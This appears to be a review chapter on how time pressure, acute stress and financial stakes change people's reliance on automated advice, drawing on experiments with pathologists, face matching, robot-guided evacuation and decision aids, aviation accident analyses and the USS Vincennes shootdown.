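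People can also catch fewer errors without accepting more bad advice. Participants' accuracy on these pairs, averaged over their first and final answers, did fall significantly as the time got shorter. Together with the percentages in the last row of the table, this means that their final answers corrected fewer of the system's errors at 2 seconds than at 10, at least partly because they saw less in the first place. The border officer's employer is left with the same missed error whether she gave up a correct suspicion because of the advice or never had time to form one.

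The faces had gone by the time participants saw the system's answer, so they couldn't check it. This makes it hard to call their acceptance of its errors over-reliance in the strict sense. The design measures how people weigh advice against their memory of faces they saw for a few seconds, without the option of looking again.

Hua and colleagues had already run an experiment with the same aim and an easier face test. The results leaned in the predicted direction but were not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers concluded that people had done too well unaided to leave much room for improvement, and chose a harder test. Although they preregistered and reported both experiments, the positive result still depends on a task they chose after the first experiment found no significant effect. Time pressure may increase reliance when a task is hard enough for the aid to be much better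 than the person.

### Pathologists with a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts, nearly all of them practising pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the percentages again with an AI system's predictions on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI system was real, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

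The pathologists' reliance, measured by a variant of the weight of advice, averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). In a regression, the weight on the AI's prediction similarly rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, while the weight on the pathologist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

This variant ignores the direction of each gap. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30 per cent, the AI predicts 20, and two weeks later the pathologist says 40. She has moved away from the advice, but her score is still 10 / (20 + 10) = 0.33. Anyone who looks at the same slide twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different numbers, and the numbers may vary more under time pressure. Part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could therefore come from this variation. The regression has a related weakness, because the first estimate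 predicts the second less well when estimates vary more.

Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent in a study by Rosbach and colleagues. They counted the cases in which a pathologist moved from the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for genetic testing, to the wrong side after a wrong prediction from the aid. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions without a countdown and 19 of 280 with one.

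In those cases, the pathologists' final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Across all images seen with the AI, the countdown added only about half a point to the average error, so a general effect of time pressure doesn't explain the gap. But Rosbach and colleagues report the gap without a statistical test. Errors within each group of 19 vary by nearly 20 points, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

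If the gap is real, a count of errors would not show it. A pathologist who moves from 20 to 27 per cent and one who moves from 20 to 55 per cent have both crossed the threshold, so each counts as one error, although the second estimate is far more misleading.

Rosbach and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both warn that most people's time pressure at work doesn't come from a timer on each item. A pathologist has a tray of specimens to finish by the evening, and a border officer has a queue. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a limit on the whole task did more harm than a limit on each item. An officer with a queue can also spend three seconds on one face and forty on the next, which a countdown on each face prevents. If she can tell which faces are doubtful, following the program on the easy ones and saving her time for the rest could make her both more reliant on it and better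 at catching impostors.

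## Acute stress and the narrowing of attention

Fear may make a border officer check a passport less carefully, even when she has no queue and plenty of time, because it affects her attention and memory.

### The first minutes

The body responds to danger through two systems. The sympathetic nervous system acts almost at once, speeding up the heart and releasing adrenaline and noradrenaline. In the slower system, which *Psychological Resilience in Surgery* describes, hormones carry a signal from the hypothalamus in the brain to the pituitary gland and then to the adrenal glands, which release cortisol.

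Mental impairment may depend more on the fast sympathetic response to stress than on the slower rise in cortisol. According to *Acute stress improves the effectivity of cognitive emotion regulation in men*, stress is most likely to impair thinking when people are tested during the sympathetic response or close to it. Researchers often measure cortisol to confirm that volunteers are stressed, so an experiment that waits for cortisol to rise may miss the strongest impairment.

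*Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a NASA review (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015), distinguishes stress from challenge. A pilot who feels able to handle a difficult situation concentrates on it and may perform better than usual, so a racing heart doesn't show that someone is thinking badly. Stress, as the review defines it, begins when he feels threatened and doubts that he can cope. His anxiety then takes up attention and working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and use at any moment.

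The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten has studied how this happens in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that keeps goals in mind and directs attention towards them. *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* (Arnsten, 2009) describes it as the brain region most sensitive to stress, and reports that even quite mild stress can quickly impair it if the person cannot control its source. *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress* (Datta and Arnsten, 2019) explains that stress releases high levels of noradrenaline and dopamine, which set off calcium and cyclic AMP signals inside the cells. These signals open potassium channels, which weakens the connections between the cells and reduces their firing.

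Meanwhile the amygdala, which responds to danger, strengthens habitual and reflexive behaviour, according to *Mechanistic insights into combined prefrontal tDCS and vagal nerve stimulation*. If the border officer normally accepts the face recognition program's answer, stress should make her more likely to accept it, but if she normally studies the face before she looks at the program, stress may strengthen that habit instead.

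Checking a machine depends heavily on working memory, because a person has to remember what the machine reported, look away, find the right instrument and compare the two. Dismukes and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoofs, Preuss and Wolf in which volunteers did a mock job interview, giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of people who appeared to be judging them. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate at a task that required them to keep updating what they held in memory. The impairment faded over roughly the same period as the stress markers in their saliva.

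Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled experiments on acute stress in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*. They found that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to change one's approach when circumstances change. People under stress became worse at ignoring irrelevant information, but better at stopping themselves from responding automatically.

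Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, argues that Shields and colleagues misclassified many of the tasks that measure inhibition. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replies that the classification followed earlier research. Evidence on flexibility is mixed. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, a later experiment, found a brief improvement, while *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* found an impairment in men but not in women. The working-memory finding is therefore the safest one to apply to checking.

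If stress does reduce flexibility, people may be slow to notice when a reliable machine becomes unreliable. Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes an experiment in which previously safe images began to come with electric shocks. Stressed volunteers were less likely than others to change their responses to those images. A payments reviewer faces a similar problem when criminals find a way to fool a program she has trusted for years, though the experiment did not involve decision aids.

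### Easterbrook's hypothesis

In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argues that people use fewer cues as their emotional arousal rises. They first drop peripheral cues, which are relevant to the task only occasionally or in part, and keep the central ones, which are immediately relevant.

He offered this idea to reconcile contradictory findings that arousal improves performance on some tasks and harms it on others. A student steering towards a target does better if she stops hearing the conversation next door. If her arousal keeps rising after she has shut out the irrelevant cues, she begins to miss ones she needs. Performance therefore suffers sooner on tasks that require many cues.

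On this account, people under stress are especially likely to skip cross-checks. A gauge that agrees with the automated aid 99 times out of 100 is relevant only the one time it disagrees, which makes it a peripheral cue in Easterbrook's sense, even if it sits in the middle of the panel.

Most early experiments tested how stress affected attention to different positions on a screen. In the 1970s Hockey asked people to track a target in the centre while watching for lights at the edges. Loud noise improved their tracking but made them miss more lights. Weltman, Smith and Egstrom gave a similar task to novice divers on simulated dives in a pressure chamber. The divers' heart rates rose and they detected fewer lights at the edges, but their performance on the central task did not change.

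People in both experiments had two tasks, as did Skitka's students, who steered and watched gauges. Dismukes and colleagues point out that stress might have made it harder to switch between the tasks, so people stayed on the central one because it needed constant attention. Loud noise can also distract people without making them anxious.

Experiments with the Stroop test, which doesn't involve a second task, have had conflicting results. People name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself, which names a different colour. If stress makes people drop irrelevant cues, the word should interfere less. It did interfere less in a study that used distracting noise and in another that combined noise, time pressure and difficulty, but it interfered more in a study by Keinan, Friedland, Kahneman and Roth that induced stress socially.

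Stress may also change how much detail people see. Lojowska et al. (2015) asked volunteers to judge the tilt of striped patterns, sometimes under threat of electric shock. The threat improved perception of coarse stripes but worsened perception of fine ones. The volunteers whose heart rates fell most, a sign of freezing, saw the coarse stripes better. The study did not test instrument reading, but the result suggests that a frightened operator could look straight at small numerals and still take in less of them than of a large warning banner.

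The competing explanation is that stress weakens deliberate control over attention. According to attentional control theory, proposed by Eysenck and colleagues in 2007, anxiety makes attention depend more on what is conspicuous or threatening and less on the person's goals. Both theories predict that a stressed pilot will notice a flashing alert. Easterbrook's hypothesis implies that he will also keep reading an inconspicuous airspeed dial that he knows is essential, whereas attentional control theory implies that the alert may pull his attention away from it.

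### Choosing before seeing all the options

In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether stress makes people decide before considering all the options. He gave 101 undergraduates multiple-choice analogies to solve on a computer. Some worked under a threat of electric shock they could control, some under a threat they couldn't control, and the rest under no threat. Nobody had a time limit.

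Keinan found that students under threat more often answered before they had looked at every alternative, and went through the alternatives in a less orderly way, than students who were not under threat. How students scanned the alternatives also correlated with whether they answered correctly.

Most earlier researchers had put people under stress by hurrying them, so they couldn't tell whether fear or lack of time made people skip alternatives. Keinan's students had time to look at every alternative and chose not to. But people waiting for a shock may also answer early because they want the test to end.

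Two details fit the theories of stress imperfectly. Arnsten's account gives uncontrollable stress a special role, but the students who could control the threat did no better than those who couldn't. Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts that people drop the least relevant cues first, but any alternative the students left unread might have been the right answer. Their disorderly scanning looks more like a loss of control over attention than an orderly narrowing of it.

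Keinan's students received no automated advice. If the result carries over to people who do, a frightened reviewer may stop reading after the first thing she sees, whether that is "block" at the top of a list or a customer's plea for help.

### One leak, two predictions

Narrowed attention can make a person rely more or less on automated advice, depending on which cue is central. Suppose an operator in a chemical plant watches two pipelines, and a decision aid recommends closing line 1. The leak is in line 2, as two pressure gauges on the side panel show. When he is calm, he uses the recommendation, the gauges, a camera picture of the yard and his colleagues' radio messages, but under acute stress he uses only one or two of these.

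| | The recommendation is the central cue | The danger is the central cue |
|---|---|---|
| What he attends to | A flashing instruction in the middle of the main screen | A gas cloud on the camera, drifting towards two colleagues |
| What he misses | The gauges, the camera and the radio | The gauges and the recommendation, which is on a side screen |
| What he does | Closes line 1 | Radios his colleagues to run |
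| Reliance on the aid | Rises | Falls |
| Verification | Falls | Falls |
| If the aid had been right | He would have stopped the leak quickly | He would have left the leak running for longer |

In both cases the operator stops reading the gauges. An experimenter who recorded glances at the gauges would see this shared effect, but measuring only how often operators followed the aid would show opposite effects of stress. Narrowing is harmless, and even helpful, when the aid is right and its recommendation is the central cue, because the operator saves time by ignoring everything else.

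The hypothesis can fit either result if the central cue is chosen after the fact. Someone can claim that the aid's recommendation must have been central if stressed operators follow it, or that the danger must have been central if they ignore it. A fair test has to identify the central cue before stress begins, for example by tracking where calm operators look first, and then measure reliance under stress.

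A 1985 accident complicates the right-hand column. China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising at about 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one engine stopped responding properly. The captain concentrated on the engine and left the autopilot connected. To keep the aircraft straight and level, the autopilot moved the flight controls to their limits. The captain did not notice the position of his control wheel or the falling airspeed, and when he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled steeply and went out of control.

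The danger was the pilot's central cue, yet he relied on the autopilot more than he should have, because an autopilot keeps flying until somebody intervenes. People who ignore an aid that only gives advice rely on it less, but an aid that acts by itself stays in control when it is ignored.

TWA Flight 843 illustrates the left-hand column. As it took off from New York in 1992, a faulty stick shaker, a device that vibrates the pilot's controls to warn of a stall, gave a false warning. The first officer felt that the aircraft would not fly and unexpectedly handed control to the captain, who landed without enough runway left. The crew had only seconds to judge the alert, so time pressure could explain the error without any narrowing of attention.

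### Errors in twelve airline accidents

Both flights are among 12 airline accidents that Dismukes and colleagues analysed. Two experts in aviation human factors read the official reports and cockpit voice transcripts, and separately listed the errors each crew made once the situation became threatening. They reconciled their lists into a single set of 212 errors, which they sorted into eight categories.

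| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding or misjudging the situation | 50 |
| Managing competing tasks badly | 36 |
| Inadvertently omitting a required action | 36 |
| Poor communication | 30 |
| Carrying out checklists or procedures wrongly | 23 |
| Poor decisions | 16 |
| Wrong physical handling of the aircraft | 11 |
| Failing to acquire information | 10 |

Of these categories, the closest to failures of attention or memory are inadvertent omissions and badly managed competing tasks, which together make up 72 of the 212 errors, or about a third. The omissions include nine cases in which a pilot failed to notice an event or the state of some item, and nine skipped checklist items. Dismukes and colleagues suspect that most of the 212 errors, of every type, came from disrupted control of attention and working memory.

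Some of the cases are easy to read as examples of narrowed attention. During an emergency descent with a cargo fire, a flight engineer repeatedly asked for the three-letter code of the airport they were diverting to, although he had received it three times. Another crew concentrated on a wing flap problem, neglected the effect of ice, and let the aircraft stall on approach.

The experts also classed 144 of the errors as omissions and 64 as commissions, with four undetermined. Both terms are broader here than in research on automation bias, since forgetting a checklist item counts as an omission whether or not a machine failed to warn the pilot. Only five of the 212 errors involved failing to seek information or discouraging someone else from seeking it, and only two involved using automation inappropriately, so the counts provide little evidence about how stress affects cross-checking of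 machines.

The accident analysis by Dismukes and colleagues can't show that stress caused the crews' errors. They inferred the stress from reports and transcripts, and acknowledge that they could not separate it from workload, time pressure, uncertainty or lack of practice. Dismukes, Kochan and Goldsmith (2018) call the situations "highly challenging and probably stressful" in a journal version of the analysis, *Flight Crew Errors in Challenging and Stressful Situations*. The researchers also chose accidents to which crew errors had contributed, and did not compare them with calm flights or with crews who had coped with similar emergencies. The comparison with calm flights matters because pilots often skip procedural steps on ordinary days too.

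In laboratory experiments, researchers can confirm that their volunteers are stressed but can't ethically put them in real danger. The threat of an electric shock is much milder than a fire on board, so experiments may understate the effects of fear. They may also overstate them for professionals, because most volunteers are novices at the task. Hammerton and Tickner found in 1968 that inexperienced army parachutists got worse at a tracking task just before a jump, while experienced ones did not. In a later study by Stokes, stress impaired novice pilots in a flight simulator but not highly experienced ones, although both groups declined equally on tasks unrelated to flying.

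The same pattern may explain why only 11 of the accident errors involved physical handling, which pilots practise constantly. Dismukes and colleagues argue that experts are still vulnerable in emergencies because they have to combine practised skills with unfamiliar tasks. They also believe that in most of the accidents the crews had enough time for the most essential tasks, had they been able to manage their work effectively. If so, lack of time was seldom the whole explanation. But a crew with enough time overall can still have too much to attend to at any one moment, and a crew dealing with a fire, a checklist and air traffic control at once would have been overloaded even if they were calm.

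## Does threat raise or lower reliance on machines?

To separate the effect of fear from the other pressures on a crew in an emergency, researchers would have to compare frightened and calm people who get the same automated advice and have one task and plenty of time. Few experiments come close. Some researchers stage a danger, some put volunteers through an unpleasant 15 minutes before the task, and others only raise the money at stake. Their results conflict.

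### A robot in the smoke

Striking evidence that danger makes people follow machines comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a conference room and later pointed the way out of a building that seemed to be on fire. All 26 participants followed it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

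*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's account of its own experiment, describes a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" that a hidden researcher steered. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. While the volunteers filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit with red lights and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had come in by. People in real evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby exit and head for the entrance they know, so following the robot may have meant going against habit.

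All 26 participants followed the robot, but only 13 of them had seen it fail. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had failed, a group of 13 would include no refusers about one time in twenty. More importantly, every participant faced the smoke. Without a calm group for comparison, the experiment can't show that the emergency made people more willing to follow. Georgia Tech contrasts the result with simulations that had no realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But people may defer more to a real robot in front of them than to a simulated one, with or without a fire.

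Following the robot may also have been reasonable, because the hallway participants had come in by was full of smoke, and a machine built to guide evacuations might well be a better guide to the exits than a visitor's own knowledge. The exploratory studies are a better test of over-reliance. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and furniture blocked the way in. Most people still did not leave the way they had come. Some followed the robot's directions, but others stayed beside the confusing robot in the corridor, which isn't the same as obeying it. These studies together involved at most 16 of the 42 volunteers. People did begin to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

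It is also doubtful that the participants felt they were in danger. They had not been told what the research was about, and the smoke and alarm were noticeable. But they had come to a university building for a study involving a robot, and when the robot lit up and pointed, some may have guessed that the fire was part of the study. Those participants would have been following the robot to cooperate with the experimenter. The researchers guess that the robot became an authority figure in the hurry of an emergency, an explanation that would also fit people who were not very frightened.

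### Stress that has nothing to do with the machine

McGuire and Bernkopf recruited 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 75 of them on active duty. Some took the Trier Social Stress Test, which involves a speech and mental arithmetic like those in the mock job interview used by Schoofs and colleagues, and the rest did a harmless version. Cortisol and reported anxiety rose only in the first group, showing that the test had caused stress.

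Everyone then did 100 trials in which they worked out which of three numbers came next in a sequence. In each trial they answered, saw the answer of an "AI partner", and answered again. The two partners were both introduced as about 90 per cent reliable, but one was right only 60 per cent of the time. Half of the participants knew that each correct answer earned them 40 cents and could see their earnings on the screen. The others did not know about the money.

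McGuire and Bernkopf found that stress had no overall effect on reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the AI's answer, but that stressed participants rated both AIs as more trustworthy. They had predicted that stress would increase reliance and leave trust unchanged. Men who did not know about the money relied on the good AI less when they were stressed than when they were calm (p = 0.034), but stress made no such difference to men who did know.

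That last finding comes from 31 men, in one of several comparisons the researchers made after the main analysis had found no effect. Pandemic closures also left the sample smaller than planned, so the experiment could have missed a modest overall effect. The experiment is still the best evidence here on acute stress itself, because the researchers confirmed the stress, let the participants take their time, and measured trust and reliance separately.

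In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Shirase (2026) tried to make participants feel happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear before they screened X-ray images with an automated aid. This worked for some of the emotions, but emotion had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. Participants' general readiness to trust, a stable trait, did predict their initial trust in the aid.

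*The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust* (Monroe and Vangsness, 2022) reports that stress did affect trust. Participants navigated mazes with an aid like a car's GPS. But the stressor was time pressure, so the result is evidence about hurry and has little bearing on fear.

Strain can even make people check more. In one experiment, 32 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. At night they looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent by day. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. The sleepy students seem to have known that they were impaired and tried to make up for it,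 though they responded more slowly on a side task. Lack of sleep isn't a threat, and the experimenters had warned everyone to check, but the result counts against any theory that impairment always makes people rely more on machines.

### When a person disagrees with the machine

People in an emergency often have a human adviser as well as an automated one. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, asked 126 students to pick the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bomb sites and enemy territory pointed to one route, and an intelligence officer in a video clip recommended another.

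Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less, and those who thought it riskier trusted the officer more. Perceived risk did not affect trust in the map. Students' choice of route did not vary significantly with workload or risk.

All the students did the same task, so workload and risk differed only in how students rated them. Mistrusting the map may have made the task harder, because it left students with only the officer's word. The workload questionnaire was also unreliable, since answers to its questions agreed poorly with each other. The map gave no explicit recommendation, so it was barely automated advice.

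Pearson and colleagues were following up an experiment by Lyons and Stokes, which used the same convoy task with 40 participants and did vary the risk. Participants relied on the automated tool more when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent from trial to trial, which would have given people a reason to prefer the tool. Even so, Lyons and Stokes's design is the stronger of the two for studying reliance, because they varied the risk themselves and observed people's choices.

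### Money at stake

Other researchers let volunteers lose money, which raises the stakes without threatening anyone with serious harm.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a final report to the US Air Force's research office, describes a seven-minute simulation in which 30 people defended a no-fly zone. Each participant guarded one side with four drones while an automated teammate guarded the other side with four more. Participants started with $50 and would lose either $10 or $40 if they scored below a set standard. They could also cross over and shoot down enemies on the teammate's side, and those with $40 at stake did so more often.

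The scoring rules determine when crossing over was worthwhile. A red enemy earned the participant 50 points if the teammate destroyed it and 30 if the participant destroyed it on the teammate's side, and it cost 30 points if it got through. If q is the chance that the teammate would destroy it, leaving it alone was worth

50q − 30(1 − q) = 80q − 30

points on average. Stepping in was worth 30, assuming the participant was sure to hit. So stepping in paid only if q was below 0.75, and the rules for the less valuable orange enemies give the same figure.

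More enemies got through on the teammate's side than on the participants' own, so people had some reason to step in. But the group with $40 at stake intervened more without scoring significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may under-rely on automation when they have a lot to lose, and make unnecessary work for themselves. The high-stakes group may also just have tried harder, since it let fewer enemies through overall, and people trying to stop every enemy will sometimes go after those on the teammate's side.

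In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation from the same university, Satterfield tested the idea that trust falls as risk rises and got mixed results. The clearer finding was that people trusted the automation less after it had failed during their training.

Two experiments with online volunteers found something closer to the opposite of Shaw's result. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had people diagnose an invented bone disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was correct on 28. Of the 52 people whose data Johnson analysed, 24 believed the disease was mild and that poor accuracy could cost them a £1.50 bonus. The other 28 believed it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

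The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with the AI and made more errors on the images the AI got wrong. They were no more accurate overall, and the median rating of trust in the AI was 3.38 in both groups. However, both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, at the top of the scale, so the raised stakes may not have felt any higher.

In the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had 3.09 times the odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI disagreed. In the raised-stakes group, the ratio was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1, so taking longer was not associated with any change in resistance to bad advice. Johnson interprets the results as showing that people who deliberated longer under raised stakes increasingly deferred to the AI's errors, which is a stronger claim than the published odds ratios support.

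In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can judge only slightly better than chance. The AI's advice was right for half of the reviews, no better than guessing. Workers earned 50 cents for each correct answer and, on a third of the reviews, lost 80 cents for each wrong one. Some saw only the AI's verdict, others saw it with the telling words highlighted, and others saw it with a written explanation from ChatGPT, which could produce one for either verdict.

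In Haduong and Smith's study, the prospect of losing money made people slower but hardly changed their accuracy. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice. Haduong and Smith had expected the penalty to make people better at telling good advice from bad, but only those who saw highlighted words benefited, accepting more good advice and resisting bad advice as well as they did without the penalty. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no explanation or a written one gave up correct first answers somewhat more often than without the penalty.

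The two experiments therefore agree fairly well. People with more to lose worked longer without becoming more accurate, and in most conditions they were more easily persuaded to abandon a right answer.

For some reviews, Haduong and Smith also gave people 30 seconds to earn the bonus. People rushed, taking about 20 seconds on average, which suggests anxiety about the clock more than a shortage of time. Haduong and Smith say the countdown made people rely more on the AI. But under the countdown, people who had an explanation accepted good advice less often and bad advice more often. If they had simply relied more on the AI, they would have accepted more of both. The countdown seems to have made people worse at judging when to follow the AI.

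### The results side by side

| Experiment | Participants | Source of pressure | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues | 26, mostly students | Staged fire | No comparison | All followed the robot; no calm group |
| McGuire and Bernkopf | 80, mostly military | Speech and arithmetic before the task | Rose | No overall effect; fell for the better AI among men unaware of the money |
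| Shirase | People screening X-rays | Induced emotions | No significant link | No significant link |
| Pearson and colleagues | 126 students | Workload and risk as rated by participants | In the map, fell with workload; in the officer, rose with risk | No significant difference |
| Shaw | 30 | $10 or $40 to lose | No comparison | Fell |
| Johnson | 52 online | Larger bonus at risk, graver disease | No difference | Followed more wrong advice |
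| Haduong and Smith | 302 online | Money lost for errors | No comparison | Depended on the explanation |

Only the first row involves anything like physical danger, and it is the row without a comparison group. Researchers confirmed a bodily stress response only in the second row.

### What could reconcile them

Some of the conflict between studies disappears when trust and reliance are treated as separate outcomes. In the Naval Postgraduate School experiment, stress raised trust but did not change reliance. Pearson's students trusted the two advisers differently, but their choices did not differ. Johnson's participants followed more bad advice without any change in trust. McGuire and Bernkopf also had people invest money in each AI as a measure of trust, and the sums were only weakly related to reliance on the better AI (a correlation of 0.20) and unrelated to reliance on the worse one.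 But Shaw and Johnson both measured behaviour and got opposite results, which the difference between trust and reliance can't explain.

It may matter more whether the pressure comes from the task that the machine is helping with. A guide robot can help someone escape a fire, and a diagnostic aid can help someone keep a bonus, but an AI partner can't help with an embarrassing speech that is already over. This would explain why reliance hardly changed in the experiments by McGuire and Bernkopf and by Shirase, where the stress or emotion had nothing to do with the task. The evidence is thin, since both are null results. The sleepy students are also an exception, because their tiredness came from outside the task but still changed how they checked. Nor does the explanation predict whether pressure will raise or lower reliance. The money in Shaw's simulation depended on the task, as Johnson's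 bonus did, but it made people rely on the machine less.

Whether threat raises or lowers reliance on machines may depend on what else the person can turn to. Pearson and colleagues describe the 2002 collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems on board told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew followed the instruction, but the second obeyed an air traffic controller who had told it to descend, and the planes hit each other.

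On this account, threatened people turn to whatever they think is most likely to save them. Shaw's participants could do the teammate's job themselves, and they did. Johnson's participants had learned about an invented disease from a short tutorial, so they had little reason to trust their own reading of a difficult image. Johnson suggests that this uncertainty, under pressure, led them to defer to the AI, and perhaps to let it share the responsibility. The people in the smoke had no other person to ask. By the same reasoning, the payments reviewer from the first section would rely on the program if she were alone and on an experienced colleague if one were sitting beside her.

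I find this the most useful of the explanations for direction, but it has exceptions.

The people in Lyons and Stokes's experiment had a human adviser and still moved towards the tool as the risk rose. Robinette's participants had another way out, with exit signs above it, and nobody took it. People who rely less on a machine also don't necessarily rely more on a second adviser. In Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people screening X-rays received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and a supposed human, and made little use of either. The account is also easy to fit after the event, because whichever source people turned to can be taken as the one they believed in. A fair test would ask people, before the threat begins, which source they believe in.

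How easily people can see the machine's errors also seems to matter. In Shaw's simulation, an enemy that slipped past the teammate visibly crossed the screen, and people with more to lose took over. Johnson's participants had to find the AI's errors in difficult images, and Haduong and Smith deliberately gave no feedback after the practice items. In both experiments, higher stakes tended to make bad advice more persuasive. Consistent with this, Satterfield found that failures in training lower trust, and the evacuees began to doubt the robot once it made obvious errors during the fire.

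The main robot result doesn't fit, because half of the participants had seen the robot lose its way a few minutes earlier and followed it anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. The second option looks doubtful, because in the researchers' own variations some volunteers followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Perhaps they saw it lit up and pointing, and assumed it had been repaired. They may also have thought that a robot could be bad at finding a conference room and still be able to find the fire exits.

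## Two test cases: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes were in danger, fighting gunboats in the Persian Gulf, when an unidentified aircraft flew towards them. They shot down the aircraft, which was an airliner. The ship's computers recorded what the radar detected and many of the buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew had believed.

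Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that uses a powerful radar and several computers to track many ships and aircraft at once. Aegis does not identify types of aircraft, and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, so the crew had to work out what each aircraft was. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

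### Seven minutes

American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles by mistake, killing 37 sailors. American commanders then received clearer authority to fire before being fired on. In the weeks before the shootdown, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

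At 09:45 the crew of Vincennes's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at them. At 10:13 Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and climbed towards the ships.

The Vincennes's radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655 when it was 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". That label seems to have been routine for traffic from Bandar Abbas, since a transport plane that took off seven minutes later got the same one. The identification supervisor checked a timetable of airline flights, but Flight 655 had been due out at 09:50 and was running late.

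Aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radar's challenge with a code. The airliner sent a civilian code, 6760, throughout its flight. The supervisor also saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s on a separate indicator, which picks up replies from one chosen distance. An operator has to adjust that distance by hand as the target moves, but the supervisor had left it set to the airfield's distance for nearly 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day let signals travel unusually far. At about 10:20 the supervisor announced a possible F-14.

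The crew sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The airliner did not answer, and Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian frequency. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the control room.

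At about 10:21 an officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. His air-warfare adviser told the regional command that the ship would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away, and the command agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Rogers held fire at 20 miles. During the next minute and a half, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and the first missile left at 10:24:22. It hit the airliner 21 seconds later, and all 290 people on board died.

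### What Aegis recorded

The airliner climbed steadily until the missile hit it.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | Decreasing |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet; 10,000 feet and declining |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

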